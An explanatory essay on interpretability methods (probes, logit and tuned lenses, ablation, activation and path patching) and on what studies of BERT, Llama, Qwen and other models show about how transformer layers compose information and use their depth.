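# How probing experiments constrain theories of how transformers compose information

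## What is measured inside a transformer, and how a measurement can rule out a theory

A transformer, the type of neural network behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody designs the steps the finished network uses to answer a question like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" Somewhere between the question and the answer, the network has to combine information about Bob, his mother and her job. A *theory of composition* is an account of which parts of the network combine which information, and in what order, to produce the output.

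Outputs alone rarely show which theory is right, because very different internal procedures can give the same answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, therefore record *activations* (the intermediate numbers a network computes on its way to an output), check what information those numbers contain, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

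### The parts of a transformer

The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The model keeps one vector at every token position, and each component adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers use it to pass information to one another.

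A *layer* has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of several *attention heads*, which work in parallel and copy information from one token position to another. Every head has four sets of learned weights. The query weights turn the stream at the current position into a kind of search request, and the key weights turn the stream at each available position into a label. The better a label matches the request, the more attention that position gets. The value weights then pick out what to take from the attended positions, and the output weights put it into a form that the head can add to the stream. In symbols, a head at position $i$ adds

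$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, the $a_{ij}$ are the attention shares, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output weights. Queries and keys settle where a head reads; values and outputs settle what it moves. In "Bob's mother", a head at "mother" might attend to "Bob" and bring information about Bob forward.

The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts, while attention mostly routes information between positions. After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary,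 and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Since every component only adds, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big( \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k) \big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the original token vector and $h'_k$ is the stream after layer $k$'s attention but before its MLP. This equation lets us trace information. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that each component's direct contribution to a logit is a separate term because unembedding is linear. A later component also receives the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, and we can isolate what each of them contributed. A *route* is a path from a component that writes to the stream to one that reads from it.

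Ferrando and colleagues' simplest case has two layers, with one head in each, and treats the heads as fixed matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The output is then

$$W_U(I + W_2)(I + W_1)x = W_U x + W_U W_1 x + W_U W_2 x + W_U W_2 W_1 x$$

There are four terms and four routes: straight through, through the first head, through the second head, and through both. (The size of the product $W_2W_1$ relative to its factors gives a *composition score*, a measure of how strongly one head can feed another.)

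Real models are more complicated. Attention shares depend on the stream, an MLP's response to two inputs together is not the sum of its responses to each, and a step called layer normalisation rescales the stream before each component reads it. Elhage and colleagues worked with attention-only models and set normalisation aside. In a full-size transformer, the sum still lists the possible routes, but finding out which ones matter for a given answer takes an experiment.

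### Reading activations: probes and lenses

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a frozen network's activations. They run many texts through the network, save the vector $h$ at one layer and position for each, and label it with the quantity, such as a word's part of speech. They fit the probe on some of the examples and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = W h + b$, and applies another function to the result if the target is a category. If the probe predicts well on the test examples, the quantity is *decodable*.

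A probe can decode information that the model does not use, because information that a component adds to the residual stream stays there until something removes it, even if no later component reads it. In causal inference terms, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a probe establishes an association, which does not justify a claim about what would happen if the activation were different. A low probe score is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since a better probe or more data might have found it.

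Even the modest claim that information is decodable needs a comparison. One option is to fit the same probe to an untrained network, whose random weights scramble the input but leave much of it recoverable. Hewitt (2024), in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, trained probes to reconstruct the grammatical tree of a sentence from ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe placed 77.0% of the tree's links correctly. Simply linking each word to its neighbour gave 48.9%, and a probe on a layer of the same size with random weights gave 59.8%, so training accounts for about 17 of the 77 points.

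Another check is to fit a simple regression to the raw input instead of the activations. If the regression does as well as the probe, the probe's result doesn't show that the network computed anything. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers on an arithmetic task and ran both checks. Regression on the raw input did much worse than probes on the activations, but for some quantities, probes did nearly as well on untrained networks as on trained ones.

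The probe itself can also learn the task. To measure this, Hewitt uses a *control task*. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it: "cat" might be number 37 in every sentence. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt's results for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo were:

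| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the large MLP can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The same problem affects comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt suggests that word identity may be easier to recover from the first layer. That would be a problem for any theory that uses the layer where probe accuracy peaks to locate a computation.

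*Description length* measures a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy. Voita and Titov, whose proposal Barez and colleagues describe, count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to specify the probe. A quantity that requires an elaborate probe therefore gets a longer description than one that a simple rule can extract, even if both probes are equally accurate.

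A *lens* needs no labels. The *logit lens* applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector, $W_U h_\ell$, and lists the tokens that the model would favour if it stopped at layer $\ell$. This assumes that middle layers encode information in the same format as the last layer, which they may not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example in which the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The *tuned lens* fixes this by learning a correction for each layer. Because training fits this correction to the model's final output, the tuned lens can skip the intermediate steps that a theory of composition describes. A newer variant, the *Jacobian lens*, weights an activation by its average influence on later outputs. Like a probe, the logit and tuned lenses don't test whether the model uses the information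 they show.

### Changing activations: ablation and patching

To find out whether a model *causally uses* a quantity, researchers have to change it and watch the output. An *ablation* removes or blocks a component or route. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer the mean because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both methods can put the model in a state that it never reaches on real text, so a wrong answer may result from the unusual state rather than the lost information.

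An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because some models have backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which later components made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only about 0.3 of what the head normally contributes.

Ablation can also target a single direction in place of a whole component. In *amnesic probing*, researchers train a probe, take its direction $w$, and subtract that direction from the activation:

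$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If the model's behaviour gets worse after information is removed, that information probably mattered, provided the removal did not damage anything else. If behaviour stays the same, the model may not need the information, or it may have a second copy.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run in place of deleting it. Heimersheim and Nanda's example uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

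1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt (the donor) and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt (the receiver), but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers, positions and components.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the method finds components that handle the landmark. It misses components that detect that the sentence is about a location, because they do the same thing in both runs.

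The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying activations from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the answer. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the correct one tests whether the activations they replace are *necessary* to keep it. If the answer needs both component A and component B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. If either A or B is enough, restoring either one fixes the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't break it. A researcher who runs only one of the two tests can therefore miss part of the mechanism.

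Patching a component changes everything downstream of it. *Path patching* limits the change to one route from a sender to a receiver. In the procedure from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the experimenter gives the sending head its donor value, holds the other heads at their original values, and records the value the receiver computes. The experimenter then runs the original prompt again with that recorded value in the receiver, and the rest of the model runs normally. This separates a direct influence from one that passes through a third head. The MLPs between sender and receiver are recomputed rather than held fixed, so "direct" here includes paths through MLPs.

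### What counts as a constraint

A *constraint* is an experimental result that any acceptable theory of composition must reproduce, given stated assumptions about the measurement. Together with those assumptions, the theory must predict something definite, and a result that contradicts the prediction counts against the theory. Suppose the theory is that the model first works out who Bob's mother is and then looks up her boss. The mother's identity should then be present at some layer before the boss's identity appears, and some route should carry it to where the lookup happens. A theory in which the model goes straight to the boss might predict that the mother's identity is absent. Theories can also predict amounts, such as how much a model must store if the second lookup needs its own copy of each fact.

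However, this result shows only that the theory and the experiment's assumptions cannot all be true. Perhaps the mother's identity was encoded nonlinearly and the linear probe missed it, or perhaps the patch was applied at the wrong token. A constraint is therefore only as strong as the independent evidence for its assumptions, which is why controls take up so much of the experimental work. Passing a test also does not prove a theory, because several explanations usually remain that the measurements cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of explanations an *equivalence class*.

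*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of a model's behavior a hypothesis explains. A hypothesis specifies which paths through the model matter on a particular dataset. The experimenter replaces the input to all other paths with unrelated text. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should not change. The average change that does occur is the unexplained effect. The proportion explained is one minus the unexplained effect divided by the change from replacing the input to every path.

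Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a well-known account of how a two-layer, attention-only model continues repeated phrases. In this account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later *induction head* uses the mark to find what followed the current token last time. They scored the account on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do not matter, and 100% means the same loss as the full model on every example. The minimal version scored 28.2%. Adding routes that pass through other first-layer heads but depend on the same token raised the score to 48.6%. The measurement ruled out the claim that the minimal paths fully explain the behavior, but it did not rule out the two-head mechanism, which may well be a large part of the explanation.

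### A toy example

A probe can read a quantity perfectly from a model's internal state even when that quantity has no causal effect on the output. Suppose a small model's state holds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and their product $xy$, with $x$ and $y$ each running from 1 to 5. The output weights are $(1, 0, 0)$, so the output is $x$, and changing the stored value of $xy$ does not affect it.

One theory is that the model reads off $x$, and another is that it takes the product and divides by $y$. Both predict the right output on all 25 possible inputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

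A linear probe for the product picks out the third number. Its $R^2$, the share of variance it predicts, is 1.00. This is weaker support for the division theory than it may seem, because a regression on the raw inputs already reaches 0.90. Over this range, $3x + 3y - 9$ is a decent approximation to $xy$. If $x$ and $y$ ran from −2 to 2, the same regression would score zero. How impressive a probe's score is therefore depends heavily on which inputs the experimenter chose.

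Patching can distinguish the theories. With $x = 3$ and $y = 4$, the state is $(3, 4, 12)$. A donor run with $x = 3$ and $y = 5$ has the state $(3, 5, 15)$. Copying only the donor's product into the first run gives $(3, 4, 15)$. The division theory predicts an output of 15/4, or 3.75, but the actual output is 3. Copying the first number from a donor with $x = 5$ does change the output, to 5, so the patch itself works and the product has no effect on the output, even though it is perfectly decodable.

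Language models seem to hold information that they may never use. The online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* discusses probes that recover whether exactly one of two features is present, even for pairs as unrelated as "this statement is true" and "this text mentions a banana". One commenter guessed that the cause was interference: if the model computes the first feature slightly differently when the second is present, that small but systematic difference is enough for a probe. Another suggested that models might compute many combinations early on, before it is clear which will be useful. Under either explanation, a probe could recover the combination even if the model doesn't need it for its answer.

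The toy model's output weights confirm that nothing reads the product, but in a real model this is an assumption that can fail. Suppose a different model does divide, but keeps two copies of the product and uses the larger one. Deleting one copy does nothing, since the other still gives 12/4 = 3. Replacing one copy with 15 raises the output to 3.75, while replacing it with 9 does nothing. Only changing both copies to 9 shows how much the model depends on the product, because the output then falls to 2.25. An experimenter who ruled out the division theory after deleting one copy would be wrong, because they assumed there was only one.

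*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) includes a theorem about the gap between patching and ablation effects. The effect of a patch depends on the difference between the donor's value and the receiver's, whereas the effect of an ablation depends on the receiver's value alone. Without further assumptions, neither effect limits the other, so a large patching effect and a negligible ablation effect can both be correct.

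A patch can also produce an effect through a direction that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when experimenters patch a direction in activation space rather than a whole component. For example, suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the feature under study, but has no effect on the output. The second determines the output, but is 0 on all normal inputs. Patching along the diagonal between them, from a donor at $(1, 0)$ into a receiver at $(-1, 0)$, changes the receiver to $(0, 1)$. This changes the output, so the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model stores the feature along the diagonal. The patch has an effect only because the diagonal combines the first number, which carries the feature, with the second, which determines the output. Patching either number alone leaves the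 output at 0.

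## Do layers build up meaning step by step?

The best-known theory of what a transformer's layers do, the *pipeline theory*, is modelled on older language software. Before neural networks became standard, programs that analysed text ran in stages. One module labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, another worked out the sentence's grammar, and later ones decided who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same person. According to the theory, a transformer does these jobs in the same order, with words in the early layers, grammar in the middle and meaning towards the end.

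The idea that layers build up meaning step by step usually comes with a claim about depth. A layer can only use what earlier layers have written, so a chain of dependent steps needs a chain of layers. If models compose their answers this way, harder questions should use more layers, and adding layers should allow longer chains of steps. Meaning could build up in order across layers even if the claim about depth is wrong, so the two ideas need separate tests.

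### The pipeline in BERT

The evidence for the ordering came from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). BERT is an older Google transformer trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of each gap. Tenney and colleagues froze its weights and trained probes on eight labelling tasks, ranging from parts of speech to *coreference* (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

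They located each task in two ways. In one, the probe read a weighted mix of all the layers, and the weights it learned showed which layers it relied on. In the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain $\Delta_\ell$ from adding layer $\ell$. The *expected layer* is the average layer, weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

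Suppose a probe scores 60 using only the word vectors, then 80, 85 and 90 as we add layers 1, 2 and 3. The gains are 20, 5 and 5, so the expected layer, which is the average layer number weighted by gain, is (1 × 20 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 5)/30 = 1.5.

In the 24 layers of BERT-large, both measures put parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. But the two measures pointed to different layers. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think early layers can resolve easy examples using shallow cues, while hard examples need more layers. Grammatical tasks tended to concentrate in a few layers, but some semantic tasks were spread almost evenly across the network, so even this study did not find a single place where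 BERT handles meaning.

Some individual sentences also broke the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a place. Once the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, the label changed to an organisation, meaning the sports team. A strict pipeline cannot go back and correct an earlier stage like this.

### How much of the grammar is word identity?

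A probe can usually predict a word's part of speech from the word alone. In Tenney and colleagues' data, probes got 89% of the tags right before BERT had added any context. As with the ELMo probes, differences between layers may therefore reflect how easily a probe can recover the word itself.

*Conditional probing* deals with this by handing the probe the word's identity for free. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, join the context-free word vector $B$ to the layer's vector $\phi$ and measure what the layer adds:

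$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

The usual comparison was $\mathrm{Perf}(\phi) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$, which penalises a layer for dropping anything the word vector could have supplied. Suppose the word alone determines the tag for 90 words out of 100, and a deep layer has kept only the information needed for the other 10. Ignoring lucky guesses, the usual comparison gives 10 − 90 = −80, even though the layer contains information the word vector lacks. Conditional probing gives 100 − 90 = 10.

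In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the usual comparison showed part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part available from the word itself fades, while the part that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. Their method also shrank the differences between layers for grammatical links, but it did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment. These results leave the order in which information first appears largely unchanged, since Tenney and colleagues' cumulative probes always had access to the word vectors too, but they undermine the idea that grammatical processing ends before later stages begin.

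Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, used an *encoding probe*, which predicts an activation from a list of known features instead of predicting features from the activation. They then refit the probe with one set of features left out. The rise in unexplained variance is what that set contributes beyond the others. If grammatical category were just a by-product of word identity, leaving out grammar would not increase the unexplained variance as long as the word vectors stayed in.

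In BERT, leaving out the grammatical features reduced the variance explained, though leaving out the word vectors reduced it more at every layer. So BERT's activations seem to contain grammatical information that word identity can't explain. How much is harder to tell, because the grammatical features include each word's position in the sentence, which BERT receives directly as an input and which may account for some of their contribution. The method also shows that a feature can be decodable yet explain little of the variance in a model's activations. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds, but phonetic features explained almost none of the variance.

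The pattern is similar in DeepSeek-V3, a far larger and more recent model with 671 billion parameters. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compared the model's vectors for pairs of sentences. Some pairs had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, and others were paraphrases. The similarity score is 0 for unrelated representations and 1 when every sentence's nearest neighbour matches. For pairs with the same grammar, the score stayed above 0.7 at every layer, provided the vectors kept word order. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, rose in the central ones and stayed high until almost the end.

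Acevedo and colleagues also estimated a sentence's meaning by averaging the vectors of its translations into six languages. Removing this component hardly affected grammatical similarity, so the two kinds of information are at least partly separable. Shared meaning does emerge after the words, then, as the pipeline theory predicts. But grammar looks less like a middle stage than something present nearly throughout. (In the first few layers, the high score may mostly reflect what the words give away about their own category.)

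### Grammar that doesn't reach the output

If the layers where grammar is most decodable supply the grammar for the output, we might expect models with better probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's grammatical tree and used each model's best layer, which was usually in the first half of the model. They compared the probe scores with results on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

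Models' probe scores predicted almost nothing about their BLiMP scores. For the standard probe, the fitted slope was 0.133, meaning that a model with a probe score 10 points higher would do about 1.3 points better on BLiMP. That slope was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.117), and the slope for the probe that predicts which word each word depends on was 0.0. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "herself" with what they refer to showed a significant relationship. Agarwal and colleagues distrust that result because a control probe trained on word similarity, not grammar, could also correlate strongly with a single BLiMP task.

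They also checked individual sentences from some of the hardest tests, comparing whether a probe recovered the link between a subject and its verb with whether the model got the agreement right. The first should predict the second, but success on one matched success on the other only 40–60% of the time. Thirty-two models is a small sample, and a probe on one layer may miss grammatical information that the model uses. Still, these results make it hard to treat the layer with the best probe score as the place where a model processes grammar.

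*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a more specific example. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who will leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. A model that picks the nearest noun gets only the first sentence right. On sentences like the second, a small Qwen3 model answered correctly 25% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while a probe recovered the right person 90.3% of the time. On a version that asked for a paraphrase, Qwen3-14B reached 58.3% and the probe 100%.

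The test has only 48 items, half of the difficult kind. Lu and colleagues also report the best probe across many layers and combinations of inputs, which inflates its score. The gap is large enough that I doubt this explains all of it.

### Merging the pieces of a word

Probes ask what a layer contains. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, changed the activations instead. A tokeniser might split "mammal" into "m", "amm" and "al". If a model has already combined these into one unit by some layer, then replacing the three vectors with a single vector should do little harm. Their method, *constituent pooling*, does this for every word or phrase in the input. With mean pooling, the tokens from position $s$ to position $e$ become

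$$\alpha([s,e]) = \frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{e} X_t$$

and the rest of the network runs on the shorter sequence. Aljaafari and colleagues also tried the sum, the maximum and the last token's vector alone. They tested eight models by their abstract's count (the setup lists nine), with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as naming the word that fits a definition. They used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. These are the drops in accuracy on the definition task, in percentage points, after mean pooling over words:

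| Model | 1% depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 9.15 | 4.94 | 2.62 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2B | 23.51 | 16.20 | 31.03 | 10.61 |
| Qwen-3B | 12.27 | 8.59 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Llama3-8B | 24.99 | 5.87 | 3.40 | 1.77 |

Keeping only the last token was far worse for some models. Llama3-8B lost 94.57 points at a quarter of its depth, so the last token of a word clearly could not replace the whole word at that depth.

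Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that composition is spread over many layers, and that models delay combining tokens because training rewards keeping the details of each one. The smaller drops at later layers are weak evidence for this, because late pooling leaves less computation to disrupt, and by the end the model reads its answer from the final position. Gemma's jump in sensitivity between 25% and 75% is stronger evidence, since a model that had steadily combined its words should have become less sensitive.

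Pooling also puts the network in a state that doesn't normally occur. As a control, the researchers pooled random groups of tokens, which reduced accuracy more than pooling by word. With pooling a quarter of the way through its layers, a fine-tuned GPT2-large kept 92.3% accuracy with word groups and 37.0% with random ones. The researchers take this as evidence that pooling measures linguistic structure and not just the effect of an unusual input. But it also suggests that the tokens of a word already share a lot of information, or at least that merging them loses less. When the researchers repeated the pooled vector to keep the original sequence length, accuracy fell to 9.7%, so the result depends heavily on how the merged vector goes back into the network.

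The paper's claim that larger models are more fragile is also weakly supported. Qwen's 3B model was more fragile than its 1.5B model, but Llama3-3B was more fragile than Llama3-8B. The paper's results are evidence against a theory in which every word becomes a self-contained unit in the first few layers, but they don't measure how many layers a model needs to understand a phrase.

### Do extra layers take extra steps?

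In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran the most thorough test of the claim about depth. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, usually on ten school maths problems, and ran supporting tests on other Llama models and Qwen 3.

The first measurement was the size of each layer's contribution to the residual stream, divided by the size of the stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream grows as layers add to it. But the direction of the contributions also changed at about the same point. In much of the first half, they tended to point against what was already in the stream, partly erasing it, while in the second half they mostly strengthened it.

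Next they skipped one layer at a time. If $\Delta_l$ is the normal contribution of a later layer and $\bar{\Delta}_l$ its contribution after the skip, the effect is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

and they took the maximum over tokens and prompts so as not to miss layers that matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it. It affected the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did, so these layers do important work, but mostly without building on one another.

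Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model now made almost no difference, apart from a few layers at the very top. Part of this follows from the architecture, since later tokens can use a late layer's output only in the few layers that remain. Late layers appear to refine the prediction for the current token and to produce little that later tokens reuse. The logit lens results fit this account, since the predictions started converging on the final output near the middle of the model.

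None of this rules out composition in the first half of the network, so the multi-step tests matter more. If a model solves a problem in stages, the numbers needed for the last stage should remain important until deeper layers than those needed earlier. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, mean ablation of the residual stream at one token and layer at a time showed that all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network, and those for later steps did not matter any longer than the others.

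They also computed a *depth score* over larger sets of questions:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of layer $l$ on later tokens. In a four-layer model with effects 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. Reverse the effects and it rises to 3. The score did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. With 20 examples per level and an average over all layers, though, a shift of a few layers could easily go unnoticed.

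Finally, they asked whether a deep model does anything that a shallow one doesn't. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's activations. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as the middle of one model with the middle of the other. Tenney and colleagues had seen a similar pattern between the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. This pattern suggests that the larger model spreads similar processing over more layers. However, a linear map can predict activations well and still miss a small new computation that matters for hard questions.

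In one of their experiments, models they trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps, whereas a fine-tuned Llama mostly did not. So the architecture permits step-by-step composition across layers, but ordinary pretraining may not encourage much of it.

### Replies to the depth study

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined *effective depth* as the point where a model moves from computing to refining, and found that it stays at roughly the same fraction of the network as models grow. Models trained to write out long reasoning were no different, and neither were harder tasks. The fraction itself depends a lot on the measure, as their results for the instruction-tuned models on school maths show:

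| Model | Layers start reinforcing the stream | Lens distribution nears the final one | Lens's top five tokens start to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

This could mean that a quarter of the layers only refine the output, or that hardly any do. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. Task format matters too. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) could remove most layers with little loss when they scored models on the likelihood of given answers, but middle and deep layers were essential when the models had to generate text.

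Averaging over a long answer may also hide the steps. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the first token of a factual answer needs more depth than the tokens after it. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using questions with one-token answers. Each prompt described a chain of 2 to 10 family relations and ended just before the word for how two of the people are related, such as "grandson".

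With the logit lens, Curth and colleagues found that some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, started to favour the right answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, and they did badly on the task regardless of length. The researchers also changed one relation in a story and patched the original activations back in, one token and layer at a time, to locate the information about that relation. In longer stories, this information generally left its original token at an earlier layer. Models therefore used more of their layers to move information between tokens when there was more to combine.

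The pattern became clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on the task. Accuracy on longer chains then rose at later layers, especially in larger models. The fine-tuned models also lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. So there is now some evidence against the strong conclusion that depth use never responds to difficulty. But in pretrained models the effect is modest and inconsistent, and it falls far short of one extra layer or block of layers for each extra step.

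### Composition in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* that composition is concentrated in the middle of the network. This seems at first to conflict with the pooling results, which suggest that composition is spread out, and with the depth study, which found little sign of it.

Their measure starts from *synergy*, the information that two sources give together and neither gives alone. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Knowing one switch tells you nothing about the light, but knowing both tells you whether it is on, so the pair has one bit of synergy. If both switches always match and the light copies them, either switch tells you whether the light is on, and the information is *redundant*.

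Zhang and colleagues recorded the size of each attention head's output at every token while a model answered ten school maths questions. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the next step was synergistic at both steps, which they call composition, and how much was redundant at both steps, which they call preservation. A head's score is its average composition minus its average preservation over all its pairings:

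$$S(h_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\big(S_{\mathrm{comp}}(h_i,h_j) - S_{\mathrm{pres}}(h_i,h_j)\big)$$

In Qwen3-8B, heads with high scores clustered in the middle layers.

The measure captures less than its names suggest. It uses only the size of a head's output, not its content. It also defines the redundancy of two sources as the smaller of the amounts of information that each gives alone, even if they give different information. If the sources are two independent random bits and the target contains a copy of both, each source gives one bit and together they give two. The rule then counts one bit as redundant and the other as synergy, although nothing has been combined. The version for two time steps has the same problem. If two heads each carry their own random bit unchanged from one step to the next, the formulas give a composition score of two bits and a preservation score of zero.

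The case for the middle layers therefore depends more on the other experiments. Zhang and colleagues gave models sequences that follow a pattern, such as "cat dog dog cat", and trained probes to name the pattern. They then tested the probes on sequences of different words, such as "oil pig pig oil". The probes transferred best in the middle layers, where the visible word's identity was harder to recover. In Gemma3-12B, removing the heads with the highest composition scores hurt accuracy most, removing random heads hurt less, and removing those with the highest preservation scores hurt least. The composition score therefore identifies heads that matter more for accuracy than random ones, whether or not it measures composition.

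The conflict with the depth study is small. Zhang and colleagues used the same layer-skipping measure and found that later computation depends most on the middle layers. Like Csordás and colleagues, they also saw middle layers write new or opposing information into the residual stream while outer layers reinforced what was already there. The depth study mainly tested whether harder problems push the work into later layers, and a fixed block of middle layers could combine information for both easy and hard problems. The studies do disagree somewhat about where this block ends. One of Zhang and colleagues' measures places the strongest composition beyond the midpoint, where the depth study found little reuse. The two studies tested different models, so the boundary may differ between them.

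The pooling experiments, such as merging the pieces of "mammal", test whether a word has become a unit, while the pattern probes test whether the model represents a relation between words. A model could work out the relations between its tokens in the middle layers even if it keeps the tokens separate for most of the network.

### What a theory of layer roles has to explain

A workable theory can include a rough order in which representations of meaning become clearer after the early layers. It also has to allow grammatical information to persist through most of the network and later context to change an earlier interpretation, as in the Toronto example. Because a model can encode who is supposed to leave and still name the wrong person, the theory needs to explain which information affects the output and why the rest doesn't.

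The current evidence best fits a broad middle region of layers that combines information across tokens, followed by layers that mostly prepare the current prediction. The middle region takes up a similar share of small and large models, and longer problems sometimes stretch or shift it by a few layers. A model could be using any of several quite different procedures there. To find the boss of Bob's mother, it might identify the mother and then her boss, or it might combine all the clues at once. Averages over whole layers can't distinguish these procedures, so researchers have to follow particular pieces of information. They have done this with two-step factual questions and with arithmetic in Claude, where intermediate results appear in order.

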